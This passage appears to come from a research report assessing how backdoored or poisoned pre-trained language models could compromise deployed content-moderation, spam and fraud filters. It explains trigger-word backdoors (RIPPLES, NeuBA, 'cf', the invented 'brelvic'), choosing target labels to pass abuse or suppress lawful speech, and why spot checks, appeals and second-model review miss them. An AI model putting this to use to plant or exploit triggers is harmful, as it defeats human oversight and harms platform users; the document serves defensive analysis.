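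Jigsaw later rebuilt the service around a new model, which Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) described in *A New Generation of Perspective API*. The model reads the individual bytes in which a computer stores text and learns how to group them, up to four at a time, whereas BERT splits text into entries from a fixed vocabulary. Staff at Jigsaw and Google pre-trained it on an equal mix of multilingual web pages and a private collection of 4.6 billion comments and messages, then fine-tuned it on 38 million labelled records. It went live in December 2021 for ten new languages, including Arabic and Chinese. Languages that Perspective already covered kept their older models at first, though Jigsaw planned to move them to the new one.

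A poisoned public download was therefore not an obvious way to compromise Perspective. Even if Jigsaw had started from one, the attacks of 2020 and 2021 might have failed. RIPPLES replaces the embedding of a rare word such as "cf", and a byte-level model has no separate embedding for any word. The attack by Shen and colleagues works through the model's layers, but in their tests it stopped working after fine-tuning on 512,000 examples, a small fraction of 38 million.

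Data poisoning was more conceivable because the private collection included comments that websites had sent to Perspective. Anyone who posted on a site that had not opted out of storage could have put text into the collection. But human annotators labelled the fine-tuning examples separately, so an attacker who supplied a comment containing a trigger could not have chosen its label.

Websites that relied on Perspective also had no reliable way to know when the model changed. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that used or studied the service, and cites a test in which researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, which cut the number labelled toxic by 49 per cent. Jigsaw had retrained the model without giving users a fixed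 version number. Without one, a website can't easily tell whether a sudden change in scores comes from an improvement, a mistake or tampering at the provider.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the decision to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool, and offers no direct help with migration. Staff at Discourse, which makes forum software and had a Perspective plugin, recommend that forums move to general language models through the Discourse AI plugin, which they describe as more flexible and cheaper.

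Hartmann and colleagues advise researchers to choose models with published weights and clear version numbers over closed services. That would solve the problem of silent changes, since nobody can alter a file that the user has already saved. But a version number wouldn't help if somebody had tampered with the file before the user downloaded it, which is a risk that Perspective's users didn't have to consider.

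### Filters built on other companies' models

The games platform Roblox uses a filter of the kind that the 2020 paper warned about. Roblox (2025) built PII Classifier to stop players from sharing personally identifiable information, such as phone numbers and social media names, or asking others for it. The company fine-tuned the classifier from XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual relative of BERT that Meta published, and has used it since late 2024. Players send an average of 6.1 billion chat messages a day. At peak times the classifier receives over 200,000 queries a second and answers at least nine in ten of them within 100 milliseconds.

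Speed is one reason to use such a small model, since a chat filter has to decide before a message appears on other players' screens. Roblox chose an encoder like BERT to balance quality against serving costs. The dependence on Meta's file doesn't mean anyone has poisoned it. An attacker would have had to alter the file at its source or get Roblox to load a different copy.

Roblox has also published the classifier's weights, and ROOST, an organisation that distributes open safety tools, offers them to other platforms. A platform that adopts the classifier has to trust both Meta, which supplied the base model, and Roblox, which fine-tuned it.

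The second version of the classifier takes in more of the conversation. According to Roblox's model card, the input contains the messages of the player being evaluated and those of the other players in the chat. If the classifier had a backdoor, one player might therefore be able to change the label on another player's message by typing the trigger. Whether this would work depends on how the attacker trained the backdoor, and the experiments of 2020 and 2021 put the trigger inside the text being evaluated.

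*Roblox Guard 1.0* is a separate and much larger model. Roblox (2025) fine-tuned it from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to check users' prompts to the platform's text-generation service and the service's replies. Game developers use that service to create conversational characters, for instance. Roblox describes the model as a safeguard for this service, not for chat between players.

Roblox Guard's training data also came partly from other companies' models. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of over 384,000 examples that combines three public datasets with synthetic text. A DeepSeek model wrote the synthetic prompts, models from Mistral, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the responses, and other models from Mistral and DeepSeek labelled them. The Qwen model was an "abliterated" version,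 meaning someone had altered it to stop it refusing requests. A backdoor in one of these models could reach Roblox Guard only through the examples it wrote or labelled, so the trigger would have to appear in that text, whereas a backdoor in the Llama base model would already be in the weights.

Singapore's government technology agency built LionGuard 2, a filter for the local mix of English, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025) report that it runs on AI Guardian, a government platform, where it can screen both users' questions to a chatbot and the chatbot's answers. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large first converts the text into a list of 3,072 numbers. A small classifier then uses the list to produce scores for six kinds of harm and an overall "unsafe" score. The agency trained only this classifier, a 3.2-megabyte file, on 26,207 texts.

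Training the small classifier would not remove a backdoor from the embedding model, because that model stays fixed. But OpenAI runs the model on its own computers, so an attacker would need access to them. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that an update by OpenAI could force them to retrain and retest the filter, and they suggest open models for developers who need reproducible results. Switching could make the filter less accurate. On a benchmark of Singlish, Singapore's form of English, its F1 score was 88.1 with OpenAI's embeddings and 61.4 with the best downloadable model they tried.

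In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 9B for platforms that want to write their own rules. A moderator gives the model a written policy and a piece of content, and the model judges whether the content breaks the policy. Zentropi, the company behind it, has released the weights, but this does not show that any platform uses the model. The model answers in under 200 milliseconds on a data-centre graphics card. The paper puts the limit for real-time filtering at 100 milliseconds, so CoPE may suit checks after publication better than live chat.

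A model that accepts any policy as input could still have a simple backdoor. The attacker would not need to know each platform's rules, because "no violation" is a useful target label under all of them. This is an inference from how the model works, and these experiments did not test it.

| Filter | Base model and supplier | What the builder trained | Documented status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PII Classifier | XLM-RoBERTa-Large, Meta | The base model, by fine-tuning | In use on Roblox chat since late 2024 |
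| Roblox Guard 1.0 | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta | The base model, by fine-tuning | Safeguard for Roblox's text-generation service; weights released |
| LionGuard 2 | text-embedding-3-large, OpenAI | A small classifier on top | In use on a Singapore government platform |
| CoPE | Gemma 2 9B, Google | The base model, by fine-tuning | Weights released |

Moderation models are often, but not always, built on another developer's model. Chakrabarti and colleagues list eleven other moderation models and what each is built on. Six come from companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, that used their own models. The other five are built on Llama or Mistral models.

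The flip rates from the earlier experiments may not apply to these filters. Roblox Guard has eight billion weights, more than 70 times as many as BERT, and the amounts of training data that weakened a backdoor in small models may not apply to a model that large either. XLM-RoBERTa-Large is the closest match to the models in the experiments.

### Abuse let through and lawful speech suppressed

In the 2020 toxicity experiments, the target label was "not toxic", and RIPPLES got almost all the abusive posts past the filter in the main tests. The equivalent on Roblox would be a message that asks a child for a phone number and gets past PII Classifier. The attacker has to type the trigger word or tell others about it, and each use leaves the word visible in the message.

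If the attacker chose "toxic" as the target label, the filter would block harmless text that contained the trigger. The trigger could be the name of a politician or a trade union, which people would type whenever they discussed that person or union. The attacker could then suppress their lawful speech without posting anything.

Each part of this attack has worked separately. NeuBA used rare symbols as triggers to make BERT label more than 90% of harmless posts as toxic. Kurita and colleagues used company names as triggers to make film reviews look positive. Neither experiment used a name to make harmless posts look toxic. Fine-tuning might remove the link between a well-known name and "toxic", but the link might survive for the name of a local campaign group, which might not appear in the victim's training data.

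Moderation filters have suppressed lawful speech even without an attacker. In an example from Jigsaw, a naively trained model gave the sentence "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. Early versions of Jigsaw's own classifier also gave high scores to "I am a gay man". Words like "gay" had appeared so often in abusive training comments that the model associated them with toxicity in any context. Hartmann and colleagues cite later studies in which Perspective disproportionately flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs.

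This history would make sabotage somewhat harder to recognize. If a filter blocked most comments that mentioned a religious minority, its operator would have good reason to suspect biased training data first. The filter's scores alone could not show which was the cause. Hartmann and colleagues point out that outsiders could measure such disparities in Perspective but not explain them, because Jigsaw had not documented who labelled the training comments or what instructions they had.

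The range of words affected might help distinguish a planted trigger from bias in the training data. Such bias usually affects a family of related words, whereas a trigger could affect one name and leave similar names alone. Lees and colleagues used a test that could reveal this difference. They built about two million sentences in 12 languages by inserting words for different identities into templates. For Korean and Japanese words meaning "homosexual", the model was no better than chance at giving harmless sentences with the word lower toxicity scores than toxic sentences without it. A test like this would expose a poisoned name only if the tester included that name.

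### How many decisions people check

A flipped label does less damage if a person sees the message before the filter's decision takes effect, but this rarely happens on large platforms. Roblox (2025) reports that users uploaded about a trillion pieces of content between 17 February and 31 December 2024. It found violations in as little as 0.01 per cent, and automated systems removed almost all of that material before other users saw it. If that figure is accurate, it amounts to about 100 million pieces, or more than 300,000 a day. Human moderators handle appeals, complex investigations and rare cases, and help improve the automated systems.

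Automated interventions may be much more common. Kaushik and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, recorded about two million chat messages in four popular games. The filter had masked part of 88,273 of them, or 4.3 per cent. The two percentages don't measure the same thing, since Roblox's figure covers all kinds of content and the filter may mask words that the company doesn't count as violations. But 4.3 per cent is probably closer to how often the filter masks a player's messages in these games.

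Even a low error rate produces more mistakes than people could review. On Roblox's own test set, the first version of PII Classifier caught 98 per cent of English conversations involving personal information and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If that 1 per cent rate held for all 6.1 billion daily messages, the filter would block about 61 million harmless messages a day. Live chat may well differ from the test set, but a backdoor that blocked another thousand messages would still be hard to notice in the totals.

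### Two comments in the same pipeline

Suppose a news site downloads a poisoned model and fine-tunes it to filter comments. The site publishes comments with a toxicity score below 0.3, blocks those above 0.9, and sends the rest to a moderator. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe this kind of triage as common on large platforms, where a classifier's confidence determines whether the system acts automatically or a person decides.

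The model has two triggers. It classifies any comment containing the made-up word "brelvic" as harmless and any comment naming the Aldmoor Tenants' Association as toxic. On a normal day, the site receives 10,000 comments. It publishes 9,500 automatically, sends 300 to moderators and blocks 200.

An abusive comment that would normally score 0.96 scores 0.02 when it contains "brelvic", so the site publishes it at once. A notice that the tenants' association will meet on Tuesday should score 0.03 but scores 0.97, so the site blocks it.

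The site pays moderators to check doubtful cases, but they see neither comment. A backdoor that moved scores only slightly would send many of its targets into the middle band, where a moderator could correct the mistake. Published attacks can push a score from one end of the scale to the other, as "cf" did with the scathing film review, so changing the thresholds would make little difference.

Thresholds matter when a backdoor is weaker. In the model card for the second version of PII Classifier, the recommended threshold is 0.60 for messages that ask for personal information and 0.10 for those that direct users to another platform. An attacker would have to push the score of a message of the second kind below 0.10 to get it through, but would only have to raise a harmless message's score just above 0.10 to have it blocked.

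#### Reports and spot checks

A reader may still report the abusive comment after it is published. The moderator would then remove it and might notice the unusual word. But filters often miss abuse, so one more miss would not look suspicious. Kaushik and colleagues, for example, found many unsafe messages that had passed Roblox's moderation.

Random checks are not much better at finding this half of the attack. If the attacker posts five "brelvic" comments a day and the moderators read 100 of the 9,500 automatically published comments, their chance of seeing at least one is

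1 − (1 − 100 / 9,500)^5 ≈ 5%

Over 30 days, the chance rises to about 80 per cent. Even then, they might have only one or two examples, and they would have to recognise that the strange word caused the mistake.

The same effort would expose the other trigger quickly. Suppose 20 of the 200 blocked comments mention the tenants' association. A random check of 100 blocked comments would contain about ten of them, all harmless and all naming the association. A site that spot-checks only the comments it publishes would see none of them.

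#### Appeals

The person who wrote about the tenants' meeting receives a notice and can appeal. If one in ten such commenters appeals, the site gets about two appeals a day over harmless comments about the association. Moderators might miss the connection if each handles only one of them. People would probably appeal less often in a fast-moving chat, because the conversation has moved on by the time anyone answers.

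A backdoor with a narrower target is harder to spot. If the trigger were the name of a private person whom commenters mentioned once a week, the same appeal rate would produce one appeal in ten weeks. The moderator would restore the comment, treat its removal as an isolated mistake and leave the backdoor in place.

Some operators have a second model check the first. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes this arrangement for subjects such as biology and self-harm, where a small classifier picks out relevant content and a larger model reviews it. If the news site copied this design, the larger model could clear the notice about the tenants' meeting. But it would never receive the "brelvic" comment, because the small classifier would have already classified it as harmless.

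#### Back into training

Corrections can weaken a backdoor if the site uses them to retrain the filter. Roblox adds a message to its training data when an appeal overturns the original decision. At the news site, each successful appeal would add a comment that contains the association's name and is labeled "not toxic", a direct counterexample to the backdoor. Reports of "brelvic" comments could provide counterexamples for the other trigger, but only if readers send enough of them.

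Other ways of choosing training examples would probably miss both triggers. One method Roblox uses for PII Classifier picks messages the model is uncertain about, but a successful backdoor makes the model very certain. A second method picks what users write after the filter blocks them, since they may be trying to get around it. That could catch someone who adds "brelvic" after an abusive message is blocked, but not someone who uses the word from the start.

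## Email spam filters

An email filter can use more information than a comment filter. Besides its text, an email comes with the sending server's address, a domain name and often links or attachments, and the provider may have years of records on earlier mail from the same sender. Researchers who test backdoors on spam leave out almost all of this, so their results describe only one part of a working filter.

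### What a filter checks besides the text

A spam filter can classify an email by its sender's reputation, without considering the wording. Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen explain in *The War Against Spam*, an early account by Google staff, that the company scored each IP address and domain by counting the spam and legitimate mail that came from it. A mailing-list post by Metro (2007), *Gmail's spam filtering*, summarises a related Google paper in which the score was roughly the percentage of a sender's mail that was legitimate. Gmail treated mail from senders below about 5 per cent as spam and mail from those above about 80 per cent as legitimate. Most senders were in one of these two groups, and a statistical filter judged only mail from the rest. Gmail has changed a great deal since then, but reputation is still one of the signals it uses.

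Sender reputation is useful only if spammers can't impersonate other senders. Three standards, SPF, DKIM and DMARC, let a provider check that a message comes from the domain it names, and Google warns that unauthenticated mail might go to spam. Since early 2024, bulk senders to Gmail have had to authenticate their mail, offer one-click unsubscribing and stay below a limit on spam reports (Wolber, 2024, *Google Steps Up The Battle Against Gmail Spam*). A spammer can still register a new domain and authenticate its mail, or send from an account with a reputable email service.

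Gmail also looks for dangerous links and warns users before they download risky attachments, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. Gmail's filters learn from users who mark messages as spam or move them back to the inbox. Kumaran's *Understanding Gmail's spam filters* (2022) calls this feedback "key" to the process.

A spam filter's text model works alongside other checks. Elie Bursztein, who leads Google's anti-abuse research, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that Gmail combined sender reputation with two classifiers, one linear and one based on deep learning, and with some methods he kept secret. He explained that Gmail combined them so that a spammer would have to get past all of them at once.

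### Gmail as an imagined victim

Shen and colleagues used Gmail and Outlook to illustrate their 2021 attack, though their conference slides name only Gmail. In their scenario, Google Cloud or Microsoft Azure "may download" a poisoned model, fine-tune it on spam and supply it to the email service. They call this hypothetical scenario realistic but offer no evidence that either company builds its filter this way.

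Google (2023) announced that Gmail's spam classifier had a new text encoder, RETVec, which turns words into numbers for the rest of the model. Google staff designed and trained the encoder themselves. The change raised the spam detection rate by 38 per cent, cut false positives by 19.4 per cent and reduced the model's use of Google's TPU chips by 83 per cent.

RETVec converts words into numbers without using a vocabulary (Bursztein, Zhang and colleagues, *RETVec*, 2023). It writes each character as 24 binary digits and uses up to 16 characters per word, which gives 16 × 24 = 384 numbers. A small network with about 230,000 weights compresses these to 256. The researchers trained the network on public word lists in 157 languages, with deliberate typing errors added, so that a misspelt word gets numbers close to those of the original and a spammer gains less by writing "pr1ze" for "prize".

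This protects against adversarial examples, not backdoors. But RETVec, like Perspective's byte-level model, has no table of word embeddings for RIPPLES to overwrite. An attacker could still plant a backdoor in the layers after the encoder, but would need access to Google's model or its training. Google has also published RETVec for anyone to use, which makes Google the supplier of a pre-trained component that other builders have to trust if they use it.

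Gmail has since added a large language model. Wen (2024) describes it in *Email scams surge over the holiday* as a model "that we trained on phishing, malware and spam" and credits it with blocking 20 per cent more spam. OODA Loop quotes Google as saying it built custom language models for this purpose and first deployed them in late 2023. Neither source names the base model, but Google makes its own language models and has no obvious reason to use one from an unknown third party.

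The Gmail scenario is therefore unlikely, though Google has not published enough about the filter to rule out every outside component. Less evidence is available for Outlook. Roychoudhury and Veldanda (2023) suggest in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters* that backdoored models may not be relevant to Google or Microsoft because both can afford to train their own filters, but this does not show what Outlook actually runs on.

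### Smaller providers

Roychoudhury and Veldanda expect small organisations that outsource part of the work to be most at risk. They tested a backdoor on a small neural network, using public emails from the SpamAssassin project. The attacker appended a quotation to a tenth of the training spam and labelled those messages as legitimate. With one quotation as the trigger, all of the test spam got through, and with another, 99.4 per cent did. Accuracy on ordinary mail was 97.9 per cent, slightly higher than without the backdoor.

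Part of this success came from the quotations themselves. An untampered filter let through 12 per cent of the spam that ended with the first quotation and 25 per cent of the spam that ended with the second. The experiment was also easier than the 2020 experiment on Enron emails, because the attacker handed over a finished filter, so the backdoor did not have to survive fine-tuning by the victim.

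Small providers often run open-source filters, which have traditionally used no pre-trained language model. Rspamd, for example, historically classified text only with Bayes, a statistical method that an operator trains on examples of spam and legitimate mail (Rspamd (2024) describes its limitations). A neural-network plugin for SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, is trained through the same system as SpamAssassin's Bayes filter. An attacker cannot compromise either method through a poisoned model download.

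Newer spam-filtering options do create a risk from manipulated pre-trained models. An Rspamd plugin can send a message's text, subject and links to a language model, either OpenAI's or one the operator has downloaded. Rspamd leaves the plugin off by default and treats the model's output as one verdict among several. The plugin also skips messages that other checks have clearly identified as spam or legitimate. A trigger in a poisoned local model would therefore help a spammer only with messages those checks couldn't clearly classify.

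Administrators can find models for Rspamd's GPT plugin through informal channels. In *Use GPT plugin with a small model locally*, a post to Rspamd's mailing list, akritrim Intelligence (2025) offered a small home-made model as "good for experimentation" and included a sample configuration. Nothing suggests that anyone tampered with the model, but an administrator who installed it would be trusting a stranger's weights. Another subscriber, usenet (2025), wrote in *How to use GPT?* that he had tried fine-tuning a commercial model on his own spam but found it too much work to keep up.

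A backdoor could also enter a spam filter through Rspamd's neural module. In the version that Stakhov (2026) presented in *Rspamd A Year of Features and LLM-Assisted Development*, an embedding model called nomic-embed-text turns the message into 768 numbers. A small network combines these with rule scores, header information and the sender's reputation. As with LionGuard 2, training changes only the small network and would leave a backdoor in the embedding model intact.

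Even complete control of Rspamd's optional, experimental neural network would have a limited effect. A sample setting in the documentation, *Neural network module*, adds 3 points to a message's total for a "spam" verdict and subtracts 3 for a legitimate one, so a backdoor could lower the total by at most 6 points. If an operator treats anything above 6 as spam, a message with 5 points from other checks would drop from 8 to 2 and reach the inbox, but one with 10 points would drop from 13 to 7 and still go to spam.

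### From a flipped label to a delivered message

Kurita and colleagues reported the best-known result for spam, a 57.8 per cent flip rate on Enron emails. Their filter judged emails by text alone, without sender records, authentication or a list of dangerous links. Roychoudhury and Veldanda went further and deleted the hyperlinks from their emails before training. Flip rates from such tests measure the share of spam that a text model mislabels, which overstates how much spam would reach an inbox.

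Suppose a provider uses the poisoned text model alongside other checks, and a spammer sends 1,000 messages containing the trigger. The text model labels 58 per cent of them as legitimate, and the other signals independently stop 90 per cent of what passes:

1,000 × 0.58 × (1 − 0.90) = 58

The spammer has fooled the text model more than half the time but delivered only about one message in 17. This result depends heavily on the 90 per cent figure, which is an assumption, not a measurement of any provider's filter. Under the same conditions, even NeuBA's flip rate of 99.2 per cent would deliver only about 99 messages. The backdoor still helps the spammer, since the untampered model's rate of 0.4 per cent would deliver less than one.

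Independence here means that the other signals are just as likely to catch a message whether or not the trigger has worked on it, which may not be true. Kurita and colleagues suspected that their trigger failed on emails with strong signs of spam, and those emails may also come from the worst senders and contain the worst links. The messages that got past the text model would then be harder for the other checks to catch too. If the other signals miss 100 of the 1,000 messages, the spammer delivers all 100 if the trigger works on every one of them and none if it works on none, compared with 58 under independence.

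Much more spam could get through if the text model's mistakes weaken the other checks. Taylor and colleagues explain that in the early Gmail system, a sender's reputation score depended partly on the filter's own verdicts. A sender of only spam would normally have a score near zero, and all its mail would go to the spam folder. If a trigger made 58 per cent of that mail look legitimate, the score could rise into the middle range that Metro describes, where the statistical filter decides. If the other signals then stopped only half of the messages that passed the text model, the spammer would deliver 290 messages, or at most 580 if they stopped none. Recipients who reported the messages would push the score back down.

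Rspamd has an optional setting that feeds the language model's verdicts into the Bayes filter as training examples. A poisoned model could thus train the Bayes filter to accept a spammer's usual wording, even in messages without the trigger.

A complete filter also makes a backdoor harder to test. In the scenario Shen and colleagues describe, the attacker plants several triggers and has to find out which one produces "not spam". Spammers can send test messages to their own accounts, but they learn only whether each message arrived, not how the text model classified it. Providers try to keep such details from spammers. Taylor and colleagues decided against sorting users' spam folders by score because the order would have helped spammers.

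### False "not spam" reports

Spammers have attacked the training of real filters through false user reports rather than tampered models. Bursztein wrote in 2018 that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not say how many reports were involved or whether any attempt changed what the filter let through.

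*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) analysed four months of user votes at a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots to control hijacked accounts and vote "not spam" on incoming spam, so that their servers could keep sending for longer. The study's detection method identified 1.1 million probably compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17 per cent.

False votes can have a large effect because honest ones are scarce. Taylor and colleagues noted that many people hardly ever open their spam folder, so few report legitimate mail the filter has put there by mistake.

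Bursztein recommends three countermeasures:

- Limit how much any user or IP address can contribute to the training data, for example by giving less weight to each further report from the same person.
- Run the newly trained classifier next to the old one on the same mail, and look for unexpected differences before the new one takes over.
- Keep a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new classifier must label correctly before launch.

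He presents these as general advice and does not say which of them Google used against the four attempts.

In these attacks, the spammers used data poisoning to try to shift the filter's general boundary between spam and legitimate mail, so that it would accept their ordinary messages. If they succeeded, the filter would become worse at recognising that kind of spam, and a fixed test set that included some would reveal the problem. A backdoor, by contrast, leaves the results on such a set unchanged unless a message in the set happens to contain the trigger. Comparing old and new classifiers on live mail could also miss a backdoor if the attacker had not yet started using the trigger.

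The spammers also needed a supply of accounts and had to keep up their attack, because honest reports could undo their work at the next retraining. Someone who poisons a published model does the work once, but then depends on a provider choosing to download it.

False reports could also plant a backdoor, as in the earlier "brelvic" example, though limits on each user's contribution would make this harder. Neither Bursztein nor Ramachandran and colleagues describe such an attempt.

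### Phishing

Phishing emails imitate messages from a bank, an employer or another trusted sender to steal passwords or money. A single success can cause the victim large losses, so Taylor and colleagues suggested treating a missed phishing message as a worse error than a missed advertisement. For the same reason, the 58 delivered messages in the example might be too few for someone selling pills but plenty for someone stealing bank passwords.

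Email providers have extra defences, some of which work after delivery. ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning* describes an earlier Gmail model that held back fewer than 0.05 per cent of messages for closer analysis. Gmail also began warning users when they clicked on a suspicious link, based partly on the web address's reputation. A trigger word in the email does not improve that reputation. However, Taylor and colleagues observed that the source and content of a phishing campaign can change every hour, which leaves little time for a bad reputation to build up.

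Link checks don't help when a scam has no link. Wen describes fake invoices that try to get the recipient to phone the scammer to dispute the charge. The filter then has to rely more on the text and the sender, so a backdoor in the text model would be more useful to the attacker. According to Wen, Gmail's newest defence is a model that evaluates hundreds of threat signals after a message has been flagged as risky. A backdoor trigger could keep a message from reaching that model if no other check flagged it.

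None of these backdoor experiments measured phishing separately from other spam, and the Enron result may not indicate how well the attack would work on phishing. If the trigger worked poorly on Enron because spam contains many obvious signals, it might work better on a phishing email that closely imitates ordinary business mail.

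## Fraud detection from text

Other kinds of fraud besides phishing also leave traces in text. When Kurita and colleagues named fraud detection as an application at risk, they cited a paper about companies that falsify their accounts. They cited it as "Rajan and Gill", but Rajan is the first author's given name. In *Financial Statement Fraud Detection using Text Mining*, Gupta and Gill (2012) propose a way to detect such companies from the wording of their financial statements. They describe it as a "conceptual paper". It has no dataset or test and does not describe a system in use.

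The plan starts with companies known to have committed fraud, identified from the enforcement releases of the SEC, the US securities regulator. It pairs each with an honest company of similar size. A program extracts the notes and other narrative from the companies' financial statements, removes punctuation, numbers and common words such as "the", and counts the remaining words, ignoring their order. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, then learns from these counts to separate fraud from non-fraud.

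None of this involves a pre-trained model. The classifier learns only from the collected statements, and BERT was not released until six years later. A made-up trigger word would have no effect, because the program has no count for a word missing from its training data. An attacker would have to poison that data, whose labels come from the regulator's own records.

*Beyond the Numbers* (Goel and Gangolly, 2012) looked for differences in writing style between real annual reports from fraudulent and honest companies. It was also a research study, so it doesn't show that anyone had used a detector based on such differences in practice.

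### Mostly numbers

Much fraud detection doesn't use a language model, so a poisoned copy of BERT cannot affect it. Banks monitor card payments using numbers and categories, such as the amount, time, place and type of merchant. According to *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023), financial firms often prefer decision trees for such data because regulators expect firms to explain their decisions.

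In the *2026 Anti-Fraud Technology Benchmarking Report* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners and the software company SAS, 79 per cent of organisations used internal structured data, such as spreadsheets and databases, to look for fraud. Only 34 per cent used internal unstructured data, which includes images and video as well as text. A quarter used AI or machine learning, up from 18 per cent in 2024. Sixteen per cent used generative AI in their anti-fraud work, and about half of those, or roughly 8 per cent of all organisations, used it to detect phishing and scams. The association invited 77,392 members and received 713 usable answers, so these figures may not represent the profession well.

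### Filings, claims and messages

Company filings have attracted the most research. In *Artificial Intelligence in fraud detection*, Ketelaar and Mićković (2025) used BERT to predict fraud from the section of US annual reports where managers discuss the year's results. Fraudulent reports tended to have more positive words, less consistent language and higher readability. The University of Amsterdam's *Can context in financial reports help detect fraud* describes a BERT model that found five times more fraudulent filings than standard text methods did.

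A finance-specific model is an obvious starting point for such a detector. *FinBERT* (2020) introduced a version of BERT pre-trained on financial documents and suggested detecting corporate fraud as a future use. Oliveira's master's thesis took up the idea and compared BERT and FinBERT with older methods on 1,850 annual reports, 414 of them fraudulent. All the reports came from companies known to have manipulated at least one, so fraud was much more common in this sample than a regulator could expect among all filings.

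Specialised models also suit an attacker because a builder may have few well-known alternatives to compare them with. Kurita and colleagues suggested that someone could pass off poisoned weights as a model tailored to a particular field.

*Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) lists adjusters' notes, legal correspondence, medical descriptions and damage reports as text available to insurers, and names BERT, Gemini Embedding and Qwen3 Embedding as models that can turn such text into numbers. It notes that if an insurer keeps the encoder fixed, the same text will always produce the same numbers. This helps with auditing, but keeping the encoder fixed would also preserve any backdoor in it.

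Good results on insurance fraud are harder to find. *Dialogue to Detection* (2026) reports that in an earlier comparison, BERT and two simpler methods achieved only modest F1 scores on written text and transcribed calls. The datasets were small and unbalanced. Privacy rules make public data scarce, so the paper recommends synthetic data.

Online shops look for fake reviews, and banks can screen messages from customers for signs of a scam. In both cases the suspect may have written the text, which gives an attacker an easy place to put a trigger.

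### What the regulator runs

The SEC publishes more about its tools than most organisations that look for fraud. Its *Semi-Annual Report to Congress* (2025) describes three that its staff built. Filer Profile highlights potentially high-risk data in a company's filings. Financial Statement Query Viewer compares numbers and narrative across filings and tracks changes in footnotes. iView does similar work with charts and filters. These tools rely on tags that companies attach to their own disclosures, and the descriptions do not mention any pre-trained language model.

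FedScoop reported that machine learning helps SEC staff manage millions of company documents, assess disclosures and identify "latent risk issues". Saifr, which sells compliance software, says in *How AI helps regulators protect and inform investors* that SEC staff analyse the topics and tone of investment advisers' filings to find possible misconduct. Topic analysis of this kind measures how often terms occur and can work without a pre-trained model.

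The SEC reported 60 internal uses of AI in 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Capital Markets*. The report's examples include handling comment letters and tracing digital assets, but not a classifier that labels filings as fraudulent. Other regulators may offer attackers fewer targets. S&P Global's *Closing the gap* cites a finding that only 2 per cent of supervisory authorities used generative AI widely in 2025, compared with 30 per cent of financial institutions.

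FinBERT's use is documented in fraud research, but not in the SEC's accounts of its tools. Banks and insurers have good reason to keep their detectors secret, so the lack of public examples is weak evidence about what they use.

### The missed claim and the framed rival

A person who commits fraud wants the detector to label the text "not fraud". The trigger could be an odd phrase in an annual report or in the description of a car accident. The annual report is riskier for the fraudster because it stays public and anyone can search it for the phrase later. Annual reports are also long, and BERT accepts at most 512 tokens at a time, so a detector has to shorten the report or divide it into pieces and combine the results. A trigger in one piece might not change the overall result.

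Insurance claims are private, so if the detector clears a false one, the insurer may pay without investigating and may never learn that it was false. An insurer that retrains the detector on past decisions would then add the claim to its training data as an honest one, with the trigger still in it, which could strengthen the backdoor. Spam filters have some protection against this because recipients can report what gets through.

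Someone who wants to harm a competitor would choose "fraud" as the target label. The trigger could be the name of a rival repair garage, so that the detector flags every claim that mentions the garage. Investigators would probably clear the claims, but the customers would wait longer for their money and might choose another garage next time.

Comparing results for claims from different garages could reveal the problem. Few organisations seem likely to do this. In the ACFE survey, only 18 per cent tested their AI models for bias or unfairness of any kind, and only 6 per cent of respondents felt completely confident explaining how AI models make anti-fraud decisions.

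### Backdoors near financial text

Direct evidence on this attack is scarce. Kurita and colleagues did not test fraud detection, and *TradeTrap* (2025), a paper on AI trading agents, describes research on adversarial weaknesses in finance as limited.

The closest text experiment involves Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that answers questions about a text by choosing from a fixed set of answers. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the danger with an invented example in which a bank asks whether a transaction should go to fraud review. The answer changes from "yes" to "no" when the text begins with "cf".

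Their actual experiment sorted customer-support messages into billing, technical support and delivery, with "billing" as the target label. They attacked NanoJev, a separate model built on a public file that users had downloaded from Hugging Face more than 900 times in a month. The attacker trained it on 1,000 clean examples plus 50 or 100 poisoned copies (5 or 10 per cent). One version used ordinary labelled training, and the other used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for the one the attacker has marked as correct. The table shows the percentage of messages containing the trigger that the model labelled "billing".

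| Training | Poisoned examples | Trigger "cf" | Trigger "james bond" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Labelled examples | 5% | 76.1 | 89.0 |
| Labelled examples | 10% | 92.9 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5% | 82.8 | 98.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10% | 96.4 | 100 |

Accuracy on clean messages rose from 84.0 per cent to between 90.4 and 94.0 per cent because the attacker's training also taught the model its task, so a builder who compared the two files would have preferred the poisoned one. The name also worked better as a trigger than the rare string, which matters for an attacker who wants to frame a rival. However, two triggers are too few to establish a general rule.

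The test may have been easier than a real attack on an insurer. The victim used the model as downloaded, so the backdoor did not have to survive fine-tuning. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, and the test set for this task had only 75 of them.

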